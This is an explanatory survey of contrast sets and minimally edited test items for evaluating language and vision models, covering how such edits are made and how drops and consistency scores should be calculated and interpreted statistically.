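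The table shows that a high test score didn't guarantee a good score on the edits. BoolQ's model scored within about four points of PERSPECTRUM's on the original test set but nearly 15 points below it on the edits. On IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, the models of the time already handled most of the edits.

### Were the edited items simply harder?

A lower score could also mean that the editors had written confusing items. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered the questions themselves, using at least 100 originals from each of four datasets and one edited version of each original. Nobody answered items they had written.

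| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Drop for people | Drop for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

On all four, the model's score fell much more than people's did. The case is strongest for IMDb, where people did equally well on both versions. On Quoref, people's scores fell nearly half as much as the model's. With samples of about this size, their seven-point drop could be chance, but the Quoref edits could equally have been somewhat harder.

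The people in this check were researchers who knew what contrast sets were for, and some had helped design the datasets. They would have read carefully, expecting small changes to matter, so ordinary readers might have lost more points. The check also omitted six datasets, including DROP and MC-TACO, where the models lost the most. Omitting DROP is more serious because some of its edits deliberately added reasoning steps, and those edits are the most likely to trouble people too.

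### How much work is it?

For most of the ten datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take 17 to 50 hours. Rewording an NLVR2 sentence took about 30 seconds, and replacing a photograph took about two minutes. Parsing edits were the slowest, at 10 to 15 minutes each. Few sentences could be altered in the required way, and the editor had to think of a natural noun phrase that changed the attachment, then redo part of the grammatical analysis by hand.

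The totals, which include checking, are sometimes higher than these averages suggest. Three people spent about 70 hours on 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes a review, and two people spent 65 hours on the 974 ROPES items. DROP's 947 edits took only 16 hours, about a minute each, and produced the largest fall in the table. MC-TACO had the second-largest fall and took almost as little time per edit. So a quick edit can be revealing if the editor knows which habits to look for.

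All of this is far cheaper than collecting a dataset. It is also cheaper than Iconary's edited phrases, which needed new games as well.

### A failure counts for more than a success

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". If a model gets a correctly labeled edited item wrong, its decision boundary is in the wrong place near the original item. But a model that gets every item in the set right may still fail on any of the many nearby items that nobody wrote.

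If a later parser handles both "with local US commanders" and "with great urgency", it might have learned what the phrases mean, or only that "urgency" tends to go with verbs. A third version, "with urgent visitors", could distinguish these explanations, but only if an editor happened to think of it.

The same limit applies to ordinary test sets, as Gardner and colleagues point out, and to every other test that samples from a larger space. Passing edits aimed at the most obvious shortcuts is still some reason to believe that a model doesn't depend on them, though it isn't proof. The more complete the editors' list of phenomena, the more informative the score.

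### Why not add new words as well?

Gardner and colleagues write that a contrast set is meant to test the dataset's original intent more thoroughly, and that its purpose "is not to introduce new challenges". The edits should therefore involve the same phenomena as the original test set. Iconary's substitution sets, by contrast, deliberately introduce a new challenge by using unseen words.

When a Guesser misses an unseen word such as "llama", the problem may be its vocabulary rather than its grasp of the task. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the parser's failure on "great urgency", because both words are common. However, a contrast set provides little evidence about how a model will handle unfamiliar input.

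In practice the two kinds of edit overlap. One strategy for Quoref was to replace names in the passage with less frequent names of the same type, which is close to what Iconary's annotators did with nouns. Some ROPES and DROP edits made the reasoning more complex. These changes go at least a little beyond the original test, so added difficulty may explain part of the models' losses on the three datasets. The parsing and NLVR2 edits follow the stated aim much more closely.

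Contrast sets also differ from *adversarial examples*. An adversarial example is an input changed to alter the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. The edits in a contrast set normally change the correct answer, to test whether the model's answer changes to match.

### CondaQA: a contrast set for negation

The largest early extension of the method concerns negation. For *CONDAQA* (2022), Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović collected Wikipedia passages containing a negated statement and had crowd workers rewrite each passage in three ways:

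- **Paraphrase:** say the same thing differently. A worker changed "uncommon", describing a form of tetanus, to "a rare form".
- **Scope:** keep a negation but change what it applies to. One passage said that both selling alcohol and carrying it outside the home became illegal during the 2020 coronavirus outbreak. In the edited version, only selling it did.
- **Affirmative:** undo the negation, for instance by calling that form of tetanus common.

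Before making the edits, the workers chose one of ten passages, so they could avoid any that were hard to edit this way, such as one about Gödel's incompleteness theorems. After editing, they wrote questions about what the negated statement implies and answered them for all four versions. Five other people answered each question in the development and test sets, and the team generally kept only questions on which at least four of them agreed.

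The resulting dataset has 14,182 questions and more than 200 ways of expressing negation, from "not" to "in the absence of". The scope edits changed the answers to 70.6% of questions, and the affirmative edits changed the answers to 77.7%. The paraphrases serve as edits that keep the answer the same. Including all three kinds of edit improves on most of the 2020 sets, because a model can't do well by always repeating its first answer or always reversing it.

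CondaQA also has features of both contrast and substitution sets, because 75 of the 171 negation cues in its test passages never occur in the training passages.

Ravichander and colleagues reported consistency for each type of edit paired with the original, and for all four versions together:

| | Accuracy | Paraphrase | Scope | Affirmative | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9 | 93.7 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 81.6 |
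| UnifiedQA-v2-3B (best model) | 73.3 | 72.8 | 55.7 | 57.2 | 42.2 |
| Model given only the question | 52.3 | 48.2 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 11.8 |
| Most common answer every time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 16.5 | 8.7 | 1.4 |

The bottom row best shows why consistency is worth measuring, since repeating the same answer every time gives almost 48% accuracy but almost no consistency. Consistency can be measured only when all four versions passed the checks, so the accuracy and consistency columns cover slightly different questions. A paraphrase score can therefore exceed the accuracy beside it.

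The best model had trouble mainly with edits that changed the correct answer. When it had answered the original question correctly, it was right on 91.0% of the scope edits that left the answer the same but only 63.2% of those that changed it. It still showed some sensitivity to negation, changing its answer in 43.5% of the 1,080 pairs where undoing the negation changed the correct answer.

### Did later models do better?

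*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-T5-11B, a larger and more broadly trained model, on CondaQA and the 2020 contrast sets, except those for parsing and photographs. Consistency rose a great deal on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb, but on BoolQ and DROP, ordinary scores improved without a comparable gain in consistency. Consistency was high in absolute terms only on IMDb, and asking the model to reason step by step didn't raise it on any dataset.

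Flan-T5 was trained on the training data of all these datasets except CondaQA. That should have helped it on the original test sets, so the remaining gap reflects fairly badly on the model. Its improvement over the 2020 models may be due to this training as well as to its size.

CondaQA has stayed in use, mainly for small models. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trained such models to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, report that this raised the CondaQA accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, from 54.1% to 67.3% and its consistency from 13.6% to 33.5%. Their own version of the training used many more kinds of negation. Training with words such as "unable" and "careless" raised BERT-large's accuracy by about three points, to 50.1%,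 and its consistency from 2.2% to 6.7%, so it still failed more than nine sets in ten. The largest model that Tan and Blanco trained has 3 billion parameters, so these results don't show how a leading model would do.

### Contrast sets since 2025

Some newer projects keep the idea of a contrast set but have a language model write the edits. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini to rewrite 500 SNLI items for each of the three labels, once for each of the other two labels, which produced 3,000 edited items. People reviewed a tenth of them. For *FLUKE* (2025), a language model wrote the edits and people then checked them. Its edits of "everyone loves dogs" include a misspelling, the passive "dogs are loved by everyone" and the reversal "no one loves dogs", so it tests whether a model's answer stays the same under harmless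 edits and also whether it changes when the meaning does.

*IntentQA* (2026), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about people's intentions in videos, combines contrast sets with word substitution. A program finds the main verb phrase or noun phrase in the correct answer, swaps it for another phrase, and replaces one of the wrong options with the result. One version of the test draws its replacement phrases from the 15% of candidates most similar in meaning, and another from the 15% least similar. The edit makes a wrong option more tempting but leaves the question, the video and the correct answer unchanged, so the result is hardly a typical contrast set by Gardner and colleagues' definition. A very similar phrase may also create a second correct option.

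Tests of video understanding have adopted all-or-nothing scoring. In Minimal Video Pairs, a collection of 55,000 questions from 2025, two nearly identical videos share a question but have different answers. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that a pair counts only if a model gets both right. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9%, while guessing would score 25%.

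*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the requirement stricter by giving each pair of videos two questions. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. The answer to each question flips between the videos, and a model completes a set only by answering both questions correctly for both videos, which guessing would achieve about 6% of the time. On 600 such sets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, answered 77.3% and 76.2% of the individual questions correctly but completed only 46.3% and 48.2% of the sets. People completed 98.2%. The two measures rank the models in opposite orders, though the differences are small enough to be chance.

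These video tests follow the logic of contrast sets but are not edits of an existing test. For TimeBlind, Li and colleagues had GPT-5 write pairs of descriptions, then found, filmed or simulated videos to match. There is no original test set to compare with, so the gap between accuracy on single questions and success on whole sets replaces the measure used in 2020, the drop in accuracy from original to edited items.

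Text-only tests can still separate recent models in this way. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) scored each of 350 families of reworded logic questions as a whole. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. Switching on explicit reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's total did not change, because a sharp drop on questions involving words such as "all" and "some" cancelled out its gains on nested negation and faulty conditionals.

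## How should scores on edited items be calculated and read?

The usual summary of results on an edited test set is the drop, which is the score on the original items minus the score on the edited ones. Its meaning depends on the kind of edit. Li and colleagues call a text feature task-relevant if it is more common with some answers than with others, and task-irrelevant if it is equally common with all of them. Answer-changing edits alter relevant features, and label-preserving edits alter only irrelevant ones. Edits that introduce an unseen word can alter either kind, and they also require knowledge that the task's training data doesn't supply.

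| Edit | What a drop can show | What the score cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in an unseen word | The model doesn't fully transfer what it learned in pretraining to the task | Whether the model relies on shortcuts with familiar words |
| Changes the answer | The model isn't sensitive enough to something that matters | How the model handles unfamiliar input |
| Preserves the answer | The model's answers aren't stable under changes that shouldn't matter | Whether the model uses what does matter |

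Errors on items with unseen words are worth checking to see whether the new word is where the model went wrong. Clark and colleagues examined 100 games that TGuesser, their Iconary guessing program, failed to win, and found that 97% of the failures involved the unseen word. However, a word can cause trouble because it is hard to draw as well as because it is new.

When an edit changes the correct answer, the wrong answers a model chooses can help show why it failed. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about which repair to recommend when a machine's sensors trigger an alarm. When they inverted the alarm conditions, the leading model still chose the original answer, now incorrect, 63% of the time. A model that was merely confused by the new conditions would have spread its errors over the other options too.

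### Invariance and directional tests

The standard versions of the label-preserving and answer-changing edits come from CheckList, a testing method with free software. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues borrowed the idea from software engineering, where testers often change a program's input and check how its output changes.

In an *invariance test*, the edit preserves the label, so the prediction should stay the same. In a *directional expectation test*, the edit should change the prediction in a certain way. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The expected result can also be a specific new answer. If two questions about England mean the same thing and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in only one, the model should no longer label them duplicates.

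Predictions usually come with a probability, which nearly any edit will shift a little, so Ribeiro and colleagues allowed some tolerance. A model failed an invariance test only if its predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. It failed the "You are lame." test if the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent, for three commercial sentiment services in late 2019:

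| Edit | Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
| Add a positive sentence | Directional | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| Add a negative sentence | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

Nobody had labelled these tweets as positive or negative. The tests don't need labels because they only compare two predictions with each other. They can therefore run on any amount of raw text, but, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out, they don't check whether either prediction is right. A model that labels every tweet neutral passes every test in the table, including the directional ones, because its score never changes. Only a test that requires a specific new answer detects this failure.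 In one such test, Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in one of two questions, and two research models wrongly kept labelling the questions as duplicates in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases.

A failure rate is also better than a drop in accuracy for measuring stability. Suppose label-preserving edits to 1,000 items turn 60 right answers into wrong ones and 60 wrong answers into right ones. The drop is zero, but the model changed its answer on at least 12% of the items even though the correct answers stayed the same.

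Some changes in correctness between the original and edited items may have nothing to do with the edit. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A model that is right nine times in ten on every item will, on average, be right on one run and wrong on the other for 18% of items (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even with no edits. Running the unedited items twice shows how often answers change by chance, and that rate can be compared with the rate of change after editing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

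### Subtracting human difficulty

An edit can make an item harder for everybody. If people answer the same items, their drop gives an estimate of the added difficulty, and subtracting it leaves the part peculiar to the model:

excess drop = (model's original score − model's edited score) − (people's original score − people's edited score)

The table applies this to the four contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues also gave to people, and to live Iconary games limited to 20 guesses. In those games, TGuesser's score fell from 96.0% to 62.9% and people's scores fell from 75.9% to 53.8%.

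| Test | Model's drop | People's drop | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 9.6 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Quoref | 15.1 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
| ROPES | 15.2 | 3.0 | 12.2 |
| Iconary, guessing | 33.1 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The subtraction works only if the people who answered the original items were as good as those who answered the edited ones. In Iconary they probably weren't, because the players came from different pools. For the edited phrases, Clark and colleagues also discarded games by people with fewer than 15 practice games and by a few players who rarely won. If the players on the harder phrases were more practised, people's drop would look too small and TGuesser's excess drop too large. TGuesser's two scores are more comparable, since its human partners came from the same pool both times.

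It also assumes that a given increase in difficulty lowers every player's score by the same number of points, which is not true near the top of the scale. TGuesser won 96% of its games on the original phrases, presumably many of them easily, so a moderate increase in difficulty should have lowered its score only slightly. People won 76% of their games on those phrases, and many more of their games were close.

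One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the ratio of wins to losses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses this as an alternative to differences in points. People's odds fell from 3.16 to 1.17, a factor of 2.7. If TGuesser's odds of 23.8 had fallen by the same factor, it would have won about 90% of its games on the edited phrases. It won 62.9%, so its extra drop compared with people's is 27 points by this calculation and 11 by simple subtraction.

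The choice of scale can change which dataset the model appears to do worse on. In points, the model's drop exceeds people's by more on ROPES than on IMDb. In odds of a correct answer, the model's drop was 2.6 times as steep as people's on IMDb and 1.6 times as steep on ROPES. Neither scale is the correct one, so a conclusion that holds on only one is weak.

A ceiling can also hide added difficulty altogether. If people score 99% on both versions, the edited items may still be harder, but not hard enough to cause more mistakes. A model's score, meanwhile, can't fall far below what it would get by guessing. On NLVR2, where each sentence is true or false, the model scored 61.1% on the edited items, only about 11 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

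Two models can be compared on the same items without testing people. Without its adaptations for unseen words, TGuesser fell from 97.7% to 54.0%, a drop of 43.7 points, compared with 33.1 for the full version. Both versions faced the same sort of phrases and started from nearly the same score, so added difficulty and ceiling effects can't easily explain the 10.6-point difference between the drops.

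### Consistency and independence

Contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, depends partly on plain accuracy. Comparing it with what accuracy alone would predict shows whether it adds any information. If a model gets a share *a* of the originals and a share *b* of the edited items right, and success on one is independent of success on the other, it will get both right in *a* × *b* of the pairs. Even without independence, consistency can't be higher than the smaller of *a* and *b*, or lower than *a* + *b* − 1.

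Gardner and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their published scores are enough to calculate it for four datasets with one edit per original:

| Dataset | Original | Edited | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 93.8 | 84.2 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 90.3 | 85.7 | 76.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| MC-TACO | 38.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
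| English parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 10.7 | 29.8 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Parsing stands out because the parser got both sentences right in only 26 of the 150 pairs, when about 45 (29.8%) would be expected if the two results were independent. It got only the original right in 71 pairs, only the edited version in 43, and neither in 10. The gap between 26 and 45 is very unlikely to be chance, and it supports Gardner and colleagues' conclusion that the parser had a fixed preference.

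The extreme case is a model that never changes its answer on yes-or-no items whose correct answers always flip when edited. If it gets 60% of the originals right, it gets only the edited versions of the other 40% right. It never gets both versions of an item right, so its consistency is zero, whereas independence would predict 24% (0.6 × 0.4).

Shared difficulty has the opposite effect, pushing consistency above the independent figure, as on MC-TACO and slightly on PERSPECTRUM. An original and its edited version usually have most of their text in common, so a hard passage makes both items harder. The two effects can cancel out, so a result close to the independent figure doesn't rule out a fixed preference.

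The three published IMDb scores can't all describe the same reviews, because the reported consistency of 77.8% is below the lowest possible value of 78.0%. The fact that it is also below the predicted 79.0% is therefore not good evidence of a slight fixed preference. The discrepancy is tiny and matters here only because the model's high accuracy leaves only about six points between the lowest and highest possible values. Consistency is much more informative for a model with middling accuracy.

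### Sets of different sizes

If a model gets 90% of items right and its errors are independent, it will get every item right in 81% of sets of two, 73% of sets of three and 59% of sets of five. Its accuracy per item is the same in all three cases, so consistency scores from sets of different sizes can't be compared directly.

A model's errors within a contrast set are not independent, so it is hard to correct consistency for set size with a formula. BoolQ's contrast sets have nearly five edits per original on average. Multiplying the published accuracies for a set of that size, as if errors were independent, gives a consistency of about 17%, but the reported figure is 59.0%. The calculation is rough because the sets vary in size, but the gap suggests that the model tended to get whole sets right and to make several errors in the others.

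A better solution is to score every set as if it had one edit. For each original, take the share of its edits that the model got right, and count this as zero if the model got the original wrong. A model that gets the original and three of its four edits right earns 0.75 for that set. The average over all sets is the expected consistency if one edit per original were picked at random, so it doesn't fall merely because an editor wrote more edits. CondaQA's separate scores for paraphrase, scope and affirmative edits solve the same problem, because each score pairs one edit with its original.

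### Paired comparison

A drop measured on a few hundred items is partly due to chance. The *standard error* estimates how much the drop would typically vary if the editors had picked other originals of the same kind. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured drop should contain the true drop about 95% of the time.

Since each edited item belongs to an original, the calculation should use pairs. Pairs in which the model got both items right or both wrong contribute nothing to the drop. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the original was right, and *c* the number in which only the edited item was right. Then:

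drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the parser, *b* is 71, *c* is 43 and *n* is 150. The drop is 18.7 points with a standard error of 7.0, so the interval runs from about 5 to 32 points.

Pairing usually makes an interval narrower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for comparing two models on the same questions because the same questions tend to be hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out. With the parser, pairing makes the interval wider. Treating the originals and the edited sentences as unrelated samples gives a standard error of only 5.6 points, but that calculation ignores the parser's tendency to fail on one sentence of a pair when it succeeds on the other, so the wider interval is the right one. Contrast sets are unusual in this respect because the fault they are designed to detect causes these split results.

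PERSPECTRUM's published scores are consistent with the model getting only the original right in 25 of 217 pairs and only the edited item right in 15. That is a drop of 4.6 points with a standard error of 2.9, so it could be chance even before people's drop is subtracted. If people answered 100 pairs, their drop is uncertain by about eight points either way. PERSPECTRUM alone is therefore not good evidence that the edits made the items harder for the model.

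McNemar's test is the standard test for such pairs and uses only *b* and *c*. Its large-sample version calculates (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), which must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The value is 6.4 for the parser and 2.0 for PERSPECTRUM's model. The free software *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) runs this test on a table of item-by-item results and can correct for multiple comparisons. That correction matters when developers sort errors by type of edit, because with 20 types and no real effects, about one will look significant by chance.

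### Several edits of one original

If a test set contains five edits of one film review, a model that misunderstands the review may fail on all five. The results are therefore not independent, and the usual standard error, which assumes independence, will be too small.

Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. Let *s* be the score on an item, *s̄* the average over all *N* items, and SE the usual standard error. The clustered version is:

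√(SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items *i* and *j* from the same group. When a model tends to get the items in a group right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On the full DROP test, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the usual one. Original questions about the same passage therefore belong in one group, along with all their edits.

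Later evaluations have adopted the method. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break European law, has 600 requests made from 60 originals and groups them by original. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* instead uses resampling, which means repeatedly drawing questions at random, each with all its paraphrases, and recalculating the result to see how much it varies. Resampling is convenient for contrast sets because it works as well for consistency as for accuracy.

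The correction can be large. *N* edits are usually counted as equivalent to N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items, where *m* is the number of edits per original and *ρ* is the correlation between results on edits of the same original. De Silva and colleagues generated 6,690 questions from 118 maintenance rules and estimated that they were equivalent to about 130 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. Statistical tests that took this into account could not distinguish the three leading models, which scored within a point of each other.

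All these formulas need a reasonable number of originals. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The intervals did worse with fewer questions, and clustering didn't fix the problem. The formulas also fail at a perfect score. If a model completed all 70 of BoolQ's contrast sets, the usual interval would have zero width, wrongly implying that there was no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, would run from about 95% to 100%.

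### How many originals does a five-point drop require?

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of five points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no drop. Miller gives a general formula for the number of questions. For one edit per original, it becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

Here *δ* is the drop, 0.05, and *D* is the share of pairs in which the model gets exactly one item right. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. On PERSPECTRUM, *D* was 40 out of 217, or 0.184, so detecting the drop would take 7.84 × (0.184 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 570 originals. Gardner and colleagues had 217, and only three of their ten datasets, DROP, ROPES and MC-TACO, had 570 or more.

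The answer depends heavily on *D*:

| Pairs with exactly one item right | Originals needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 40% | 1,250 |
| 76% (as in parsing) | 2,380 |

Detecting a large drop takes far fewer originals. If the original and edited items are scored differently in a fifth of the pairs, about 60 originals are enough to detect a 15-point drop, so most of the drops that Gardner and colleagues reported are too large to be due to chance.

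*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two models on the same edited items. Across many tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on a question is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of one of them. By this rule, detecting a five-point difference between models that score around 85% takes about 400 originals. Comparing the two models' drops takes more originals, because each drop has its own error. If those errors are unrelated, it takes about twice as many as measuring one model's drop.

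Miller's worked example gives 969 questions for a three-point difference between two models, but the calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. The stated assumptions, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a correlation of 0.5, imply a variance of 1/12, which gives about 727 questions.

Writing more edits of each original adds less information than finding more originals. With 200 originals, five edits of each, and a correlation of 0.5 between results on edits of the same original, the 1,000 edits give about as much information as 333 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of edits of those 200 originals would give no more information than 400 independent ones.

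Running the model several times on each item and averaging the results can help more, and it needs no new items. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, a paired comparison of single answers can detect a difference of about eight points. Averaging repeated answers reduces that to two to four points.

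## Does it matter whether a verb or a noun is swapped?

How much scores drop on edited items also depends on which word the editor replaced. Iconary's drawing program sometimes left an unfamiliar verb out of its picture, and several studies of captioned photographs have found verbs harder than nouns. But verb and noun edits are hard to compare fairly because they usually differ in more than part of speech.

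### One word in a sentence

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) took premises from SNLI's training set and turned each into a hypothesis by replacing a single word. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". These two sentences contradict each other because SNLI's rules treat them as descriptions of the same event. A program made the substitutions from word lists, and three crowd workers checked each pair. Every replacement word occurred in SNLI's training set, so the new pairs do not test unseen words.

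The 8,193 resulting items are easier for people than SNLI's own (an estimated 94.1% correct against 87.7%), but the models of the time did much worse on them. ESIM, a network that aligns the words of the two sentences, fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, and two other models fell by 24 and 33 points. A simple rule that looked up only the original word and its replacement in WordNet, a database of relations between words, scored 85.8%, so the items required little more than knowing how the two words are related.

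| Category | Example | Items | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 99.7 |
| Colours | red, blue | 699 | 96.1 |
| Instruments | harmonica, harp | 65 | 90.8 |
| Antonyms from WordNet | sitting, standing | 706 | 74.6 |
| Other antonyms | loves, dislikes | 1,147 | 70.4 |
| Rooms | kitchen, bathroom | 595 | 69.4 |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 25.4 |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 3.3 |

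Verbs appear only among the antonyms, probably mixed with adjectives. ESIM scored above its average on antonyms, while its scores on nouns ranged from 3% to 91%, so these results give no evidence that verbs are harder than nouns.

Much of the variation came from the training data. Glockner and colleagues counted how many training contradictions had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis. ESIM was right 40.2% of the time when there were no such examples, 91.4% when there were five to nine, and 98.5% when there were a hundred or more. A comparison of verbs with nouns that ignores these counts could mainly measure which word pairs appeared in the training data.

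### One noun in a caption

The best-known noun edits to image captions are in FOIL, a dataset that Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) describe in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. They started from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with at least five human-written captions each. A program replaced one noun in a caption with another from the same broad category, so "bicycle" could become "motorcycle" but not "dog". It replaced a noun only if more than one caption of the photograph mentioned it, and never inserted the name of an object that annotators had labelled in the picture. Of the remaining false captions, it kept the one that a captioning model scored as most probable. FOIL has 297,268 pairs of a true and a false caption, for 97,847 photographs.

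The best model, HieCoAtt, judged 64.1% of captions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It accepted 91.9% of the true captions but rejected only 36.4% of the false ones. A majority vote of three people rejected 94.5% of the false ones. HieCoAtt's success varied with the pair of words swapped. It caught every caption in which "skis" had replaced "racket" and none in which "airplane" had replaced "motorcycle". Shekhar and colleagues found that the two strongest models failed more often when the words were close in meaning or when either word was common in the captions.

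A few of the captions meant to be false were arguably true. All the raters accepted a cat lying next to "an opened keyboard", which replaced "laptop", since an open laptop does have a keyboard. The raters also accepted "Blue and banana large birds", which the program produced because it treated the colour orange as the fruit.

### Subject, verb and object in photographs

FOIL contains no verb edits. To compare verbs with nouns directly, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, built SVO-Probes, which keeps the sentence and changes the picture. They extracted triplets of subject, verb and object from Conceptual Captions, a set of three million web images with text, and paired triplets that differ in one word:

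- **Subject:** girl, lie, grass → **puppy**, lie, grass
- **Verb:** girl, lie, grass → girl, **sit**, grass
- **Object:** girl, lie, grass → girl, lie, **beach**

They then searched the web for photographs of each triplet. Crowd workers confirmed that a photograph showed all three parts and wrote a sentence for it. Three more workers checked that the sentence did not also fit the photograph found for the other triplet, and 68% of pairs passed. SVO-Probes covers 421 verbs in over 48,000 image-sentence pairs. About 12,000 of the pairs match. Roughly 5,000 have a mismatched subject, 23,000 a mismatched verb and 8,000 a mismatched object.

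Seven versions of an image-and-text model all did worst on verbs and best on objects. The table gives the percentage of mismatched pairs that three models rejected:

| Model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained on Conceptual Captions | 39.5 | 27.8 | 52.4 |
| Same, without one of its image-training objectives | 59.7 | 45.5 | 74.1 |
| Base model, trained on MS-COCO instead | 66.0 | 55.5 | 73.4 |

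The base model accepted 93.8% of the matching pairs, so it was mostly accepting any sentence with roughly the right nouns. MS-COCO is much smaller than Conceptual Captions, but people wrote its captions for the pictures, whereas the web text in Conceptual Captions often describes a picture loosely. Hendricks and Nematzadeh suspect that the base model learned to accept partial matches from these loose captions.

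Two further results suggest that "verbs are harder than nouns" is too simple. For 21 nouns that occur in both positions, the base model rejected 42.9% of mismatches when the noun was the subject and 56.4% when it was the object. That difference is larger than the one between subjects and verbs in the table's first row. Hendricks and Nematzadeh also ran the same models on FOIL, where only nouns change. The base model rejected 11.8% of the false captions and the MS-COCO version 49.0%, each below the same model's score on verbs in SVO-Probes. FOIL selected for false captions that are easy to mistake for true ones, so the datasets aren't equally difficult, but replacing a noun with a closely related one can clearly be harder to detect than replacing a verb.

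### People and actions in video

In *Exposing the Limits of Video-Text Models through Contrast Sets*, Park, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested models that choose one of five captions for a video. The four wrong captions normally describe other videos, but Park and colleagues replaced one with an edited copy of the correct caption.

Some edits changed a person. For YouTube clips, "A woman is pushing her stroller" became "A man is pushing his stroller". For film clips, the program exchanged one character's name for that of another character of the same gender in the same film. Other edits changed the verb phrase. The language model T5 proposed replacements, and automatic filters removed those that were ungrammatical, rare or too close in meaning to the original. Crowd workers also wrote verb edits by hand. These are the scores of CLIP4CLIP, one of the strongest models tested, and of people by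 majority vote:

| Videos | Who answered | No edited caption | Person edited | Verb edited by program | Verb edited by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | CLIP4CLIP | 98.4 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 80.2 |
| YouTube | People | | | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Film | CLIP4CLIP | 72.9 | 69.1 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| Film | People | | | 90.2 | 92.8 |

On YouTube clips, verb swaps were about as hard as person swaps. On film clips, CLIP4CLIP scored 12 to 15 points lower on verb swaps than on person swaps. The person swaps changed a gender or a name, though, which is not much like replacing "dog" with "cat", and nobody measured how well humans handle them. CLIP4CLIP did slightly worse on the human-written verb edits for YouTube clips and slightly better on those for film clips, so it mattered little whether a human wrote the edit.

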